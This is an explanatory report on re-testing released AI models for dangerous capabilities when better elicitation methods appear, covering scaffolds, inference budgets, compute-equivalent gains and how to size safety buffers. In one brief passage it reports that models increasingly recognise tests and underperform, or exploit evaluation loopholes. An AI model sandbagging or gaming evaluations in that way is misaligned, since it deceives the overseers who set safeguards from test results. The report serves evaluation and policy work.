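# Re-testing released AI models when better ways of drawing out their abilities appear

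## What a capability test shows and why its result can become out of date

A dangerous-capability test measures how well an AI model performs tasks that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or solving practical problems in work with a virus. Companies run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. Both use the results to help decide what safeguards a model needs. A result shows what the testers could get the model to do at the time. If people later find better ways to use the same model, it may do things it failed to do in the test, and a decision based on the old result may be wrong.

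### Tests and thresholds

An ordinary benchmark counts how many tasks of some kind a model can do. A dangerous-capability test instead measures how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Laboratory advice that does little for a novice without a laboratory may do a good deal for a trained team that has one.

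Testers cannot let the harm happen in order to measure it, so they rely on substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists two common designs. In a relative capability assessment, the developer checks whether a new model scores lower than an earlier model that it judged safe enough to release. In a bottleneck assessment, it checks whether the model has a specific capability that a harmful project would need. A relative assessment can mislead if the judgment about the earlier model is out of date. If new methods have since made the earlier model dangerous, a new model that scores just below it may be dangerous too.

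A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a rule or policy requires stronger safeguards. In the European Union, the main example is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies sign it voluntarily, but according to the European Commission, developers of the most advanced models can rely on its Safety and Security chapter to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the chapter, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's unofficial copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier above the level the model has reached. Developers choose the levels themselves but must do so in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this critical because it prevents a company from relaxing its tolerance just before a launch.

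If the developer finds the risks unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has dealt with them, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting the release. A score that is too low therefore means the model reaches the public with weaker protection than the threshold would have required.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A model that completes a task in a fair test has shown that it can do the task. If it fails, another tester might still have got it to succeed with different instructions, software or time limits. A score is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

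*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's test score can depend on how long the model is allowed to run. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave up to 12 models much larger running budgets than testers usually allow, on seven benchmarks. They measured the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and plotted the share of tasks solved against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has captured only part of what the model could do. The curves were still rising for all ten models that attempted a set of computer-security exercises, even with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. On a medical benchmark, by contrast, all six models had levelled off within the customary 16,000 tokens. The team compared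 results within and beyond the usual budget on five benchmarks. The extra tokens added about 12 percentage points on two of them and at most slightly more than one point on the other three.

A flat curve does not establish the limit of a model's ability either. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used the same simple methods for every model, and they warn that a different scaffold or set of tools might have produced gains where theirs produced none.

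So a score alone is incomplete. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits the methods used to draw the capability out as a claim about a testing configuration. A result that is useful for a rule would read something like "at least 40 out of 100, with these tools and this budget, in this month".

The lower bound also depends on accurate scoring. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The score is too low if a model recognises a test and performs below its ability, and it can be too high if a model uses a loophole to collect points for tasks it cannot really do. Testing conditions can also raise a score above what the model would achieve in real use. In half of the main experiment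 by McFadyen and colleagues, the software told the model whether each answer was correct, which helped a great deal on one benchmark of expert questions. A real user may not have this feedback, although someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out whether the attempt worked.

### Elicitation and its main forms

Elicitation is technical work to bring out the most that a trained model can do. The simplest form is prompting, or changing the instructions. For example, a tester might ask the model to divide a long task into steps before it starts. Testers can also give the model tools, such as a command line, which lets it run a program it has written, read the error message and fix the fault.

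A scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and retry. For example, a scaffold might keep a list of finished steps and show it to the model at every turn, so that the model can keep track of its progress in a task that takes hours. Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples, such as solved security exercises. Unlike the other methods, it produces a modified copy of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.

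Inference compute is the computation used to run a model. A tester can use more of it by letting the model work for longer, or by having it propose eight next steps and picking the best. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a scaffold that took the second approach, using another model trained on human ratings to pick the best step (METR, 2024). A post-training enhancement is a method that improves a model after its main training and costs little compared with that training.

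The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares the effect of such techniques to that of using five to twenty times more training compute. Researchers call this measure compute-equivalent gain. The paper also describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Elicitation is easy to do badly. When METR ran two open-source scaffolds on its tasks, both did noticeably worse than its own very basic scaffold with the same model.

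How much elicitation a test needs depends on which user the testers have in mind. A well-funded group can build scaffolds and pay for long runs, while a lone amateur may manage only a few good prompts. According to the summary of the EU Code's relevant appendix in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must match their elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and to how the developers expect people to use the model.

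### Three reasons why a released model may exceed its result

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model in January on 100 computer security tasks, and it completes 40. This is below the rule's threshold of 60, so the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards. In September, a research group publishes a new scaffold, and with it the model completes 61 of the same tasks, though its weights have not changed.

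The rise from 40 completed tasks in January to 61 in September could have two causes. One is under-elicitation, which means that the January result was too low because the testers did not make good use of methods that already existed. They may have overlooked a better scaffold that was already in wide use, or cut the model off too early. The other is a later gain, an increase in what an unchanged model can do that comes from methods invented after the test. The September scaffold might, for example, rest on an idea that nobody had in January. Both causes can occur together, and repeating the January test with the best methods available that month would help separate them. If the model again completes 40 tasks, the whole rise of 21 is a later gain. If it completes 50, the January testers missed ten, and the later gain is 11.

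A developer can also change the model or how people can use it. It may train the model further, connect it to a new tool or let customers run it for longer on each request. Some of these changes leave the weights the same, but the developer still decides to make them, which matters for a re-testing rule. In this report, a developer's change includes selling its own model with a new scaffold, even if the scaffold is a new invention.

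METR separated these effects in its experiment on GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. It first tested OpenAI's successive versions of the model with METR's simplest scaffold, and the success rate rose from 5% to 30%. It then kept the last version fixed and improved its own methods, which raised the rate to 38%, though this increase was not statistically significant. The figures come from an old generation of models and are weak evidence of the size of gains today. Testing in this order is still a good way to separate the effect of the developer's changes to the model from the effect of the tester's methods.

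A test result can become out of date even if the developer doesn't change the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it. On that account, the evaluation stays valid until the next update. This is a fair contrast with the paper's main concern, systems whose weights would keep changing as people used them, but the claim is too strong for frozen models. In the invented case, the model has passed the threshold by September with the same weights it had in January.

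Some developers say explicitly that their tests reflect the tools available at the time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades companies' safety policies, quotes one company's policy of preparing the tested model for tools and scaffolding "in the current ecosystem". This is a sensible guard against under-elicitation, but it cannot cover tools that do not exist yet. The review gave the policy 25% for its account of how the company allows for post-training enhancements.

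### Why a rule may treat the three differently

The clearest reason to require a re-test is that the developer was at fault in the original test. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises under-elicitation. A developer that ignored a well-known scaffold may have broken this requirement, but a developer cannot break it by failing to use a method that nobody had invented. Other cases are less clear, such as when a technique appeared in a paper a week before the test or was known only to a competitor. Elicitation is partly a craft, so a low result does not prove that the developer was careless.

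A developer that is not at fault may still have had reason to expect that someone would find a better way to use its model. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. The developer cannot know which method will come next, when it will come, or how much it will add. But under the EU Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the report that a developer sends to the regulator must set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

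The last difference is who learns of the change first. A developer knows its own plans first, so a rule can require it to test before it acts, and the EU Code does this for deliberate changes that reach the market. A later gain may first appear in a research paper or a public software repository, or an attacker may find it and keep it secret. Developers can't report gains they don't know about, and for these the Code asks for an update within a reasonable time after the developer becomes aware of them. Under-elicitation is often discovered when an outsider repeats the test and gets better results.

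### A buffer and repeated testing

*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the theory of such tests, explains why even a careful developer has trouble accounting for later gains in elicitation. The developer can test its model against a stand-in for the most dangerous user it expects, but it probably cannot construct a stand-in for the whole community of machine-learning researchers, who may keep improving their methods for years after the release. The essay describes two responses, forecasting the improvements and monitoring for them, and regulators have a corresponding measure for each.

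Forecasts can be used to set a buffer, which is the gap a rule keeps between a model's measured capability and the threshold to allow for error and later gains. The EU Code calls this a "safety margin", and the Future of Life Institute copy lists under-elicitation and capability improvements after the assessment among the things it should cover. In the invented case, with a buffer of 25 points, the stronger safeguards would apply from a score of 35, so the model would have needed them in January. With a buffer of 15 points, they would apply from 45, and the developer could have released the model as it did.

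Monitoring leads to re-tests, which are new capability evaluations of an already released model. A rule that relies on re-tests needs a trigger, a date or event that makes one obligatory. With a re-test every six months, the developer of the invented model would have tested it in July, before the scaffold appeared, and again the following January, four months after the model had passed the threshold. A trigger tied to the publication of important new methods could have led to a test in September. The response to a bad result depends on how people access the model. A hosted model runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner, who can change or withdraw access to it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and those copies stay in use whatever the developer does.

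## Measuring what later methods add to an unchanged model

To measure how much a later method adds, a tester runs the old and new methods on the weights the developer originally released, using the same tasks and budget, and compares the scores. Research groups often demonstrate a new method on the best model they can get, so the tester repeats the comparison on a newer model to check whether the reported gain also holds for older ones.

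Keeping the weights fixed is harder with a hosted model, because the developer can put a new version behind an old name. The tester then needs access to a dated version that the developer has not altered. Rerunning the old method is also safer than relying on its original score. The grading software or the computers that run the tasks may have changed since the first test, and the tester could mistake the effect of those changes for that of the new method.

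If a new scaffold uses ten times as many tokens as the old one and the score rises, some of the rise may come from the extra tokens. The original testers could have allowed those tokens with the scaffold they had, so that part of the rise would be under-elicitation. Testers can measure it by giving the old scaffold the larger token budget too. However, some scaffolds help only in long runs, so a comparison at one small budget could miss a real gain. Running both scaffolds at several budgets addresses both problems but takes more compute.

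### Two models and two methods

In an invented example, an old model completes 20 of 100 tasks with an old scaffold and 32 with a new one. A newer model completes 35 with the old scaffold and 60 with the new one.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| New model | 35 | 60 | 25 |
| Gain from the newer model | 15 | 28 | |

Later methods raise the old model's score by 12 points, from 20 to 32. A regulator who has read only about the new model's results might add its 25-point gain to the old model's 20 and expect a score of 45. If the threshold for stronger safeguards were 40, the regulator would demand them for the old model even though its score is below the threshold.

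Comparing 20 with 60 would be even further off, because it mixes the effect of the scaffold with the effect of the model. How the 40-point rise divides between them depends on which is changed first. Changing the model first gives 15 points to the model and 25 to the scaffold, while changing the scaffold first gives 28 to the model and 12 to the scaffold. The 13-point difference appears only when the new scaffold and the new model are used together. There is therefore no single answer to how much of the progress came from scaffolds, but this scaffold clearly adds 12 points to the old model.

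A tester could instead predict the old model's result by assuming that the new scaffold multiplies both models' scores by the same factor. It multiplies the new model's score by about 1.7, and applying that factor to the old model's score of 20 gives 34, close to the true 32. With other numbers, the proportional estimate might be the less accurate of the two. The tester can find out which estimate is better only by running the old model.

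The example also does not account for chance. Suppose each of the four runs makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks, and treat the runs as independent. The standard error is then about 6 points for the old model's 12-point gain and about 9 points for the 13-point difference between the two models' gains. One pass through the tasks would therefore be weak evidence that the scaffold helps the new model more. Testers can reduce the error by using more tasks, making several attempts at each, and comparing results task by task.

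The newer model may also have been trained on some of the tasks, which would increase its scores for a reason unrelated to the scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues raise this possibility for the newer models they tested on public mathematics problems.

METR tested one version of GPT-4, then a later version with the same methods, and then that later version with better methods. It did not report how the first version would have done with the better methods, which is the result that matters most for a rule about released models.

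### Converting a gain into training compute

A gain of ten points on one benchmark may be a larger advance than a gain of ten points on another, so researchers have looked for a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as an enhancement. In principle, a researcher finds it in three steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
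2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.

The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C. In the invented example, suppose that the new model differs from the old one only in having five times as much training compute. With the old scaffold, that fivefold increase adds 15 points. If every further fivefold increase also adds 15 points, the old model's gain of 12 points is equivalent to multiplying its training compute by 5^(12/15), or about 3.6. The new model's gain of 25 points is equivalent to multiplying its compute by 5^(25/15), or about 15. Because the same scaffold has a different compute-equivalent gain on each model, evaluators still need to test the old model even if they convert the result into compute.

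The main review that uses the measure is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023). It sorts post-training enhancements into five classes and estimates their gains and costs. The table gives one example from each class.

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the usual cost |
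|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions of fact, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Getting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that tries out actions, reflects on failures and searches for better ones | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
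| Choosing among solutions | A trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Better training data | The model writes coding puzzles and learns from solutions that pass a check | Over 22 on coding puzzles | About 0.04% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, though one project that fine-tuned a model on a large set of scientific papers used about 10%. These figures leave out human labour. In one case, people labelled about 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take about 1,100 hours even at five seconds a step.

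The reviewers ran no experiments and often could not follow the three steps exactly. Instead, they searched published results for a small model that used the enhancement and beat a larger model that did not. For example, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to tools beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so they put the gain at more than 20. In the invented example, this method would compare the old model with the new scaffold, which scores 32, to the new model with the old scaffold, which scores 35. The old model scores slightly lower, so the gain would be somewhat less than five.

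In other cases the reviewers assumed that each doubling of training compute raises the score by the same number of points. One research group had improved how it trained a checker for mathematical solutions, which raised the score by 8 points. A larger model with about 200 times more training compute had scored 20 points higher with the ordinary checker. The 8-point gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

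The conversion has several weaknesses, most of which Davidson and colleagues point out. If extra training compute does little for a particular benchmark, a modest improvement converts into a very large factor. Their steady-relation method gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, and they considered some estimates of this kind implausibly high. The estimates for step-by-step prompting were probably too high as well, because the largest model in the comparison had too little training for its size. The reviewers found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with data from more recent models.

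The results that Davidson and colleagues relied on were also not a random sample. Researchers who introduce a technique have a reason to choose benchmarks on which it does well, and to compare it with a larger model when that makes it look good. Many of the gains were also narrow. For example, the model with tools did no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in the individual figures but consider them informative as a group.

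The compute-equivalent gain has no meaning for scaffolds on many agent tasks, which is its most serious gap for a rule on re-testing. A language model without a scaffold cannot run a program or browse the web, so no amount of training compute would let it match a model with a scaffold on those tasks. Partly for this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for several scaffolds and suggested comparing one scaffold with another instead.

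The review also gives little information about when a method appeared relative to the model. Its scaffolding example is the closest to a gain from a later method. With that agent, GPT-3.5 beat its successor, GPT-4, on the programming benchmark when GPT-4 had only a simple prompt. But the agent used about 80 times as much inference compute, so part of the gain may have come from the extra compute alone. Davidson and colleagues also had to rely on outside estimates of the compute used to train each model.

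The figures come from models released up to 2023, and developers have since built several of the techniques into their products. Once a developer has trained a model to reason step by step before it answers, a user gains much less by asking it to do so. The review establishes that cheap methods could produce improvements that would have been expensive to get by training a larger model, but it does not give a factor that a regulator could apply to a model released in 2026.

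### What larger running budgets add

The inference-compute study by McFadyen and colleagues offers better evidence on current models, although it varies budgets rather than comparing methods from different dates. It includes 12 models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026), but no benchmark covers all 12. The main experiment uses six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three successive ones from each company.

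These six models attempted five benchmarks. TerminalBench covers command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro covers software engineering, and FrontierMath covers expert-level mathematics. HealthBench tests medical answers, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. The researchers added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, which cover a partly different set of models. One is a suite of 71 exercises in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

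All models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. Each attempt had a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's summary of it. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the software ended the attempt if the model kept submitting the same one. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

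The researchers summarised the attempts in a cumulative success curve. For a task that a model either solves or fails, let sᵢ be 1 if attempt i ever produces a correct answer and 0 if it does not, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens used when the correct answer first appears. The result of that attempt at a budget of t tokens is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average over all n attempts:

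S(t) = [S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + Sₙ(t)] / n.

Suppose a model makes five attempts. One succeeds after 200,000 tokens, another after 800,000 and a third after 3 million, while the other two fail. The curve rises to 20% at 200,000 tokens, 40% at 800,000 and 60% at 3 million. A tester who stopped every attempt at one million tokens would report 40%.

The curve never falls, because an attempt counts as a success even if the model finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates were lower on most of the benchmarks. The curves therefore suit cases where the user can recognise a correct result, and are too generous otherwise.

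The next table compares results at the largest budget in common use with results at the study's limit. The figure after each ± is the spread across models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens (upper end) | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
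| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The budget increase varied by benchmark. The study's limit was less than twice the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro and less than one and a half times on TerminalBench, so small gains on those two mostly reflect the long runs testers already allow. That explanation doesn't fit HealthBench, where scores hardly moved even though the budget grew about 600-fold.

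The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are almost as large as the averages, so an average gain of 12 points is a poor guide to any single model's gain. The FrontierMath figure also rests on only 12 problems, so one problem is worth more than 8 points and the average gain is less than one and a half problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback accounted for much of the difference, with a gain of 15.5 points when the software told the model whether its answer was correct and 8.3 when it did not.

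For older models, it is more useful to look at where the curves flatten. The researchers treated a curve as flat if, at the end of the tested range, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened early, while later models generally kept improving. In the simulated network attack, the oldest of the five models also stopped making progress within the tested range. The newest levelled off too, but because it had already completed most of the steps.

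The team also measured how steeply each curve rose once a model had begun to succeed, and compared this with the models' release dates using Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if every newer model has a steeper curve than every older one, and 0 if there is no relation. It was 0.94 on the cybersecurity exercises and 0.6 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. Six models make 15 pairs, and a value of 0.6 means the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of them. On the other three benchmarks the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.2, so newer models showed little or no tendency toward steeper curves.

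A separate analysis of individual tasks found that newer models mainly solved tasks that older ones could not solve at all, and were more consistent. They used fewer tokens only on some benchmarks. Older models may therefore stop improving because they lack an ability that more time cannot supply. On cybersecurity exercises and hard mathematics, a regulator who assumed that the previous year's model would gain as much from a larger budget as the newest one would probably overestimate the older model.

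The error can also go the other way. McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten independent attempts instead of using it all on one, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where an answer counted as a success if it reached the median score. The other three benchmarks gained between 3 and 6 points. On all five, newer models tended to gain less than older ones, and on FrontierMath three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt.

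A re-test that gives an old model a single very long run could therefore miss a method that suits it better, such as many short attempts. An intruder could realistically make many short attempts, but they help much less when the user cannot check the answer. These comparisons also cover only six models, so they are better evidence that gains differ between generations than of how large the difference is.

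If newer models get more out of long runs, they may also get more out of future scaffolds that depend on long runs. This is plausible, but McFadyen and colleagues did not measure it.

### How much a score depends on the scaffold

A recent example of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 analysis by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

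The lower score came from the Standard harness, a minimal scaffold that is the same for every company's models. It carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

These two scores are the best that ARC Prize observed with each scaffold, and they come from different settings for how hard the model reasons. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The gap between the scaffolds therefore ranged from about 36 to about 80 points, depending on a setting that is independent of the scaffold. At the maximum setting, the run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $17,300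 compared with about $26,100 for the Standard harness.

ARC Prize published both results for the same model together, so the gap shows how sensitive the score is to the scaffold rather than a change over time. If a regulator had seen only the lower score and the higher one had come out a year later, the difference would have looked like a gain made since the first test, even though OpenAI's features already existed then.

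OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a similar case, in which the company investigated the low official score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning, had the software summarise old messages instead of deleting them, and ran the public games again. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

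The company was already using both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The rise is therefore a case of under-elicitation if the official score is meant to measure the most the model can do. ARC Prize had not meant it that way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That choice is sensible for ranking models but poor for a decision about a capability threshold, because a user who wants to do harm has no reason to leave useful settings off.

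The two models also provide a real example of the error in the invented table. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own launch coverage, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's came from a different one. The difference falls from 92 points to 55 when both models use the Standard harness.

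These sources do not provide enough information to complete the table. OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, while ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on games it does not fully publish. With the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games against an official result of 7.8%, which suggests the public games are easier. These figures do not show whether the newer model gained more from the better scaffold.

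### Older models with newer scaffolds

Other comparisons have found much smaller effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports tests of two released models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR ran the models in its own default scaffolds and in Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Neither company's scaffold seemed to do better than METR's.

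This is close to the experiment a regulator would want. GPT-5 had been out for about six months, and METR used newer versions of the companies' scaffolds than in its earlier checks. But METR was testing whether specialised scaffolds beat its own, and it did not compare a scaffold from the time of each model's release with a later one. A result for two models on one kind of task also cannot rule out large gains for other models or tasks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from a public leaderboard of AI agents and found that the choice of scaffold can sometimes matter nearly as much as the choice of model.

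METR's result and ARC Prize's may differ because the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold left the model without access to its earlier reasoning, a specific fault that a better scaffold could correct. A tester who starts with a competent scaffold may gain much less from improving it. If so, a regulator who sees a large jump in a re-test should look for a weakness in the original test before concluding that methods have improved.

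Few published studies appear to have deliberately re-run older models with scaffolds invented after the models' release. There is more evidence on fine-tuning, because anyone can apply new methods of training models to reason to older models with open weights. There is no good estimate of how much a year of new scaffolds improves an unchanged model, which would be the most useful figure for setting a buffer. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues listed the rate of improvement over time, and whether the total gain has a ceiling, as questions for future research.

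Developers could supply much of the missing evidence with modest effort. When a developer tests a new model with a new scaffold, it could also run the new scaffold on the model it released a year earlier, and run the new model once with the old scaffold. It would need to keep the old weights, the old scaffold and the original tasks usable.

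## Setting a buffer for gains that have not yet occurred

To set a buffer, a regulator has to estimate how much new methods will add to a model's abilities before anyone tests it again. There is little evidence for any particular figure, but the calculation is short, and writing it out shows which assumptions determine the result.

### The calculation

1. Choose the period that the test result must cover. It runs from the test until the developer has finished the next test and acted on the result.
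2. Estimate how large the gains over that period might be, and how likely each size is.
3. Choose how large a chance of crossing the threshold to tolerate.
4. Find the gain that later methods have only that chance of exceeding. Require stronger safeguards for any model that would reach the threshold with that gain.

In symbols, let C be the measured capability, θ the threshold, and G the unknown factor by which later methods will multiply the model's capability during the period. If the tolerated chance is p, the buffer B is the smallest number for which

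P(G > B) ≤ p,

and the model may keep its ordinary safeguards if C × B < θ. With a tolerated chance of 5%, B is the 95th percentile of the gain. If the test reports points instead of multiples, the regulator adds the buffer to the score instead of multiplying.

The tolerated chance of crossing depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model with weak safeguards would do 19 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model is then better whenever the chance of crossing is above one in 20, so the rule should tolerate 5%. Nobody can measure either harm well, but anyone who picks a buffer is at least implicitly judging how the two compare.

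The calculation also needs a scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for deciding what safeguards the company's models need, uses effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A model with four times the effective compute of an earlier one performs as well on the relevant tasks as the earlier one would have with four times the training compute. This scale is convenient because a compute-equivalent gain multiplies a model's effective compute, so an enhancement worth 3x triples it.

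### How long a buffer lasts

Suppose that later methods multiply a model's effective compute by r every year, at a steady pace. After T years the gain is r^T. A buffer of factor B runs out when r^T equals B, so it lasts

T = ln B / ln r years.

| Buffer | Gains of 3x a year | Gains of 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 6x | 1.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 10x | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |

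These durations apply to a model that only just passes. A model further below the threshold has more time.

The 3x a year figure comes from a footnote in which Anthropic estimated how fast the effective compute of leading models grew between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic multiplied growth in training compute (4.2x a year), better training algorithms (2.8x) and post-training enhancements (3x) to get about 35x a year. It called the 3x figure an informal estimate. That figure also describes progress at the frontier, where the newest methods are applied to the newest models, so an older model may gain less. The 10x column is a pessimistic case for illustration and has no source.

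The choice of rate matters more over longer periods. A regulator needs a buffer of 1.7x at the slower rate and 3.2x at the faster one to cover six months, but 243x and 100,000x to cover five years. Open-weight models need separate treatment partly because their buffer has no end date.

The 10x buffer is close to one proposed in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper about rules that apply to models above a certain amount of training compute. The paper suggests that regulators add a buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" for future enhancements. It also argues that, for the foreseeable future, there is probably a limit to what enhancements can add. If all future methods combined could never add more than 10x, a 10x buffer would always be enough. But nobody has measured the limit, and the paper does not derive its figure from one.

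This assumes the original measurement was right. If the testers under-elicited the model by a factor of two, they used up half of a 4x buffer before release. The remaining 2x lasts less than eight months with gains of 3x a year, and less than four months with gains of 10x a year.

### Sudden gains

Steady growth is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Most of the enhancements in the 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues had compute-equivalent gains above 5x. A single 5x enhancement exceeds a 4x buffer, even if the developer tested the model the week before.

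Suppose a rule requires a re-test every six months and each test takes a month, so the buffer must cover seven months of gains. The regulator tolerates a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. She believes that gains are smooth but doesn't know the rate. Her middle estimate is 3x a year, and she sees a 5% chance that it is above 10x. She needs a buffer of 10^(7/12), or about 3.8x, so 4x is just enough.

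If gains instead come only in 5x jumps at random times, the jumps must occur about every 18 months on average to produce the same long-run growth of 3x a year. The table shows the chance that later gains exceed the buffer under each assumption.

| Assumption | 4x buffer, seven months | 4x buffer, one year | 6x buffer, seven months | 6x buffer, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth at an uncertain rate | 4% | 35% | Under 1% | 17% |
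| Random jumps of 5x | 33% | 49% | 6% | 15% |

With smooth growth, testing every six months makes a 4x buffer fairly safe. With jumps, the same buffer fails in a third of cases, and the frequent tests help much less. (The smooth figures assume a bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of the rate, and the jump figures assume that successive gains multiply.)

In this example, a larger buffer reduces the risk only if it covers another whole jump. Raising the buffer from 4x to 4.9x achieves nothing, while raising it to 6x cuts the seven-month risk from 33% to 6% because the buffer then covers one jump. To get the risk below 5%, the regulator would need a 25x buffer, which covers two jumps. Real enhancements vary in size, and the 2023 figures may be too high, but a drafter should still ask how large a gain a single new method could plausibly bring, as well as how fast methods improve in an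 average year.

### SaferAI's forecast

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has supported one attempt to estimate r, the rate at which a system built on a given base model improves as people add enhancements. Two researchers who sign as Eli and Joel began with the 2023 collection of compute-equivalent gains and looked for a trend over time. They argued that anyone assessing the risk of publishing a model's weights, or of having them stolen, has to count the enhancements that will come afterwards.

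They described their results as "very rough estimates" and warned that the work involved a lot of guesswork, some of it poorly justified. Their summary gives no yearly rate. Its main conclusion is that the existing data are insufficient and a better forecast needs experiments.

One experiment they proposed would measure how well enhancements combine. If two methods each give a 5x gain and help in different ways, together they may give 25x. If they fix the same weakness, the combined gain may be little more than 5x, and only then would a 6x buffer be enough. They also wanted to test models directly on benchmarks related to dangerous capabilities, because the compute-equivalent gain on an average task may not reliably predict the gain on a particular dangerous one.

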